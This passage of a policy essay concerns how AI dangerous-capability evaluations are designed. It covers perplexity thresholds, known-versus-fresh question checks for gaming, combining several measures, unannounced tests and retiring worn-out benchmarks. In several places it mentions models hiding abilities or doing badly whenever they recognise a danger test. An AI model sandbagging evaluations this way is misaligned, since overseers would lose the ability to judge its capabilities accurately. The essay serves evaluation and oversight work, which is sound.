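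Perplexity is probably best used to flag capable models, but not to clear the others. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan as saying that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. A model with very low perplexity is therefore likely to be capable and should get extra scrutiny. A model with higher perplexity may be just as capable, since reinforcement learning may have improved it or somebody may have gamed the number, so it should still have to take the other tests.

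An independent body would have to choose the text and run the measurement. OpenAI's figures use its own code, and the blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that the company admits it had little held-out text. Leaking the text would do less damage here than on a leaderboard, because a model that had trained on it would predict it better and look more dangerous, so a company would have no reason to cheat that way.

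### Compare known items with fresh ones

Testers can look for gaming by giving a model some questions that the developer knows and others that are new. Suppose a model gets 48% on 500 known questions and 61% on 500 fresh ones of equal difficulty. The standard error of the difference is about 3.1 percentage points:

> √(0.48 × 0.52/500 + 0.61 × 0.39/500) ≈ 0.031

The 13-point gap is about four standard errors, which chance would produce only about once in 30,000 tries. If the threshold is 60%, the model crosses it only on the fresh questions. Memorised answers give the opposite warning sign, a higher score on the known questions.

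The organisers should treat the fresh score as the real one. With 500 questions, a score of 61% has a standard error of about two points, so the model's true level could be slightly below the 60% threshold. If the public text puts the burden of proof on the developer, the threshold still counts as crossed.

The calculation depends on the two sets being equally hard. The simplest way to ensure this is to write 1,000 questions together and choose at random which 500 to release. The number of questions also matters, because with only 100 in each set, the same gap would be less than two standard errors and could well be luck.

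Fresh questions are affordable for some tests. Each WMDP question cost about $50, so another 500 would cost about $25,000. Questions that need a virologist's own experience will cost more. The organisers should treat any set of questions as known once they have sent it to a developer's servers.

This check can't show whether the developer or the model caused the gap. It also misses a model that does badly on anything resembling a danger test, since both scores would be equally low. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors give a model extra training to bring out abilities its developer has hidden. The same approach might help if the model itself is hiding them.

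### Use several measures and some surprise

A developer that wants to hide an ability has a harder job if any one of several measures can trigger the safeguards. Suppose each of three tests catches a dangerous model 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. At least one will then catch it about 97% of the time:

> 1 − 0.3^3 ≈ 97%

But if each test raises a false alarm for 5% of safe models, about 14% of safe models will set off at least one alarm. That rate is acceptable if an alarm leads to closer testing, but too high if it leads straight to a halt.

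If all three tests can fail for the same reason, their errors won't be independent. For example, a model that recognises danger tests could do badly on all three. The measures should therefore differ in kind. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan wants to keep loss as an early warning and combine it with a broad capability score, tests of whether models can escape monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research.

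However, a broad score can't replace a threshold for a particular danger. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the index uses item response theory, a statistical method that places models and benchmarks on a single scale of difficulty. It can estimate a model's overall level from only some of the benchmarks. A model unusually good at biology but average at everything else might get a reassuring overall score.

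Unannounced tests address the weakness that Volkswagen exploited. If a model is already on sale, a tester could use an ordinary customer account to send harmless proxy tasks at random times and compare the results with those of the official test. The developer should agree to the general practice beforehand, so that it doesn't close the account or sue. Customers can't reach unreleased models, but Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. Those evaluators could choose when to test and which internal model to examine, without giving notice.

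### Set the trigger below the danger level

Companies will tend to stop just short of any published threshold, as Nvidia did. This does less harm if the threshold is set some way below the level that worries experts, because a model that falls just under it is still fairly safe. A lower threshold also gives the developer time to prepare safeguards.

The size of the gap should depend on how fast models are improving. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since then. Suppose experts consider 0.70 dangerous and safeguards take four months to prepare. At the recent pace, the trigger should be about 0.05 higher:

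> 0.70 + 0.156 × 4/12 ≈ 0.752

OpenAI's internal model, at 0.732, has already passed that point. At the same pace, the next models would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months. At the earlier pace, the same formula gives a trigger of 0.707, so a gap chosen in 2025 would have left too little time by late 2026, even though the danger level had not changed. However, 0.70 is only the top of Pachocki's range, and nobody has shown that it is dangerous.

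An early trigger will also catch some harmless models, so the first duties should be light. A model that reaches 50% on a danger test might need outside testing, one at 55% might need close monitoring, and one at 60% might need full safeguards. A developer then gains less by lowering a score from 61% to 59% than if every duty began at 60%.

### Replace tests before they wear out

Even a test that nobody games will eventually stop distinguishing between models. The newsletter Understanding AI describes how this happened to MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark from 2020. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so an ungamed score can't get much above 93%. Companies have since stopped reporting MMLU results.

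Dropping a danger test is riskier than dropping an old leaderboard because it may remove the reason for a safeguard. Once every new model crosses a threshold, a company can plausibly argue that the test no longer means anything. The old threshold should therefore stay in force until a replacement is ready, and someone other than the developer should decide when to switch.

The organisers also need to check that the new threshold isn't accidentally more lenient, which they can do by giving both tests to the same models. Suppose three models score 55%, 60% and 65% on the old test, and 30%, 36% and 41% on the new one. A trigger of 60% on the old test then corresponds to about 36% on the new one. The best models for this comparison are those whose training ended before the old test became public, because gaming of the old scores would distort the result. If those models are too weak to get near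 the threshold, human experts can take both tests instead.

SWE-bench Verified lasted 18 months, so a yearly review seems sensible for tests of fast-moving abilities. The organisers should announce what would trigger an earlier review, such as a gap of three standard errors between scores on known and fresh questions. An emergency change should take weeks, since the US government took a year to close the loophole that Nvidia had found within weeks.
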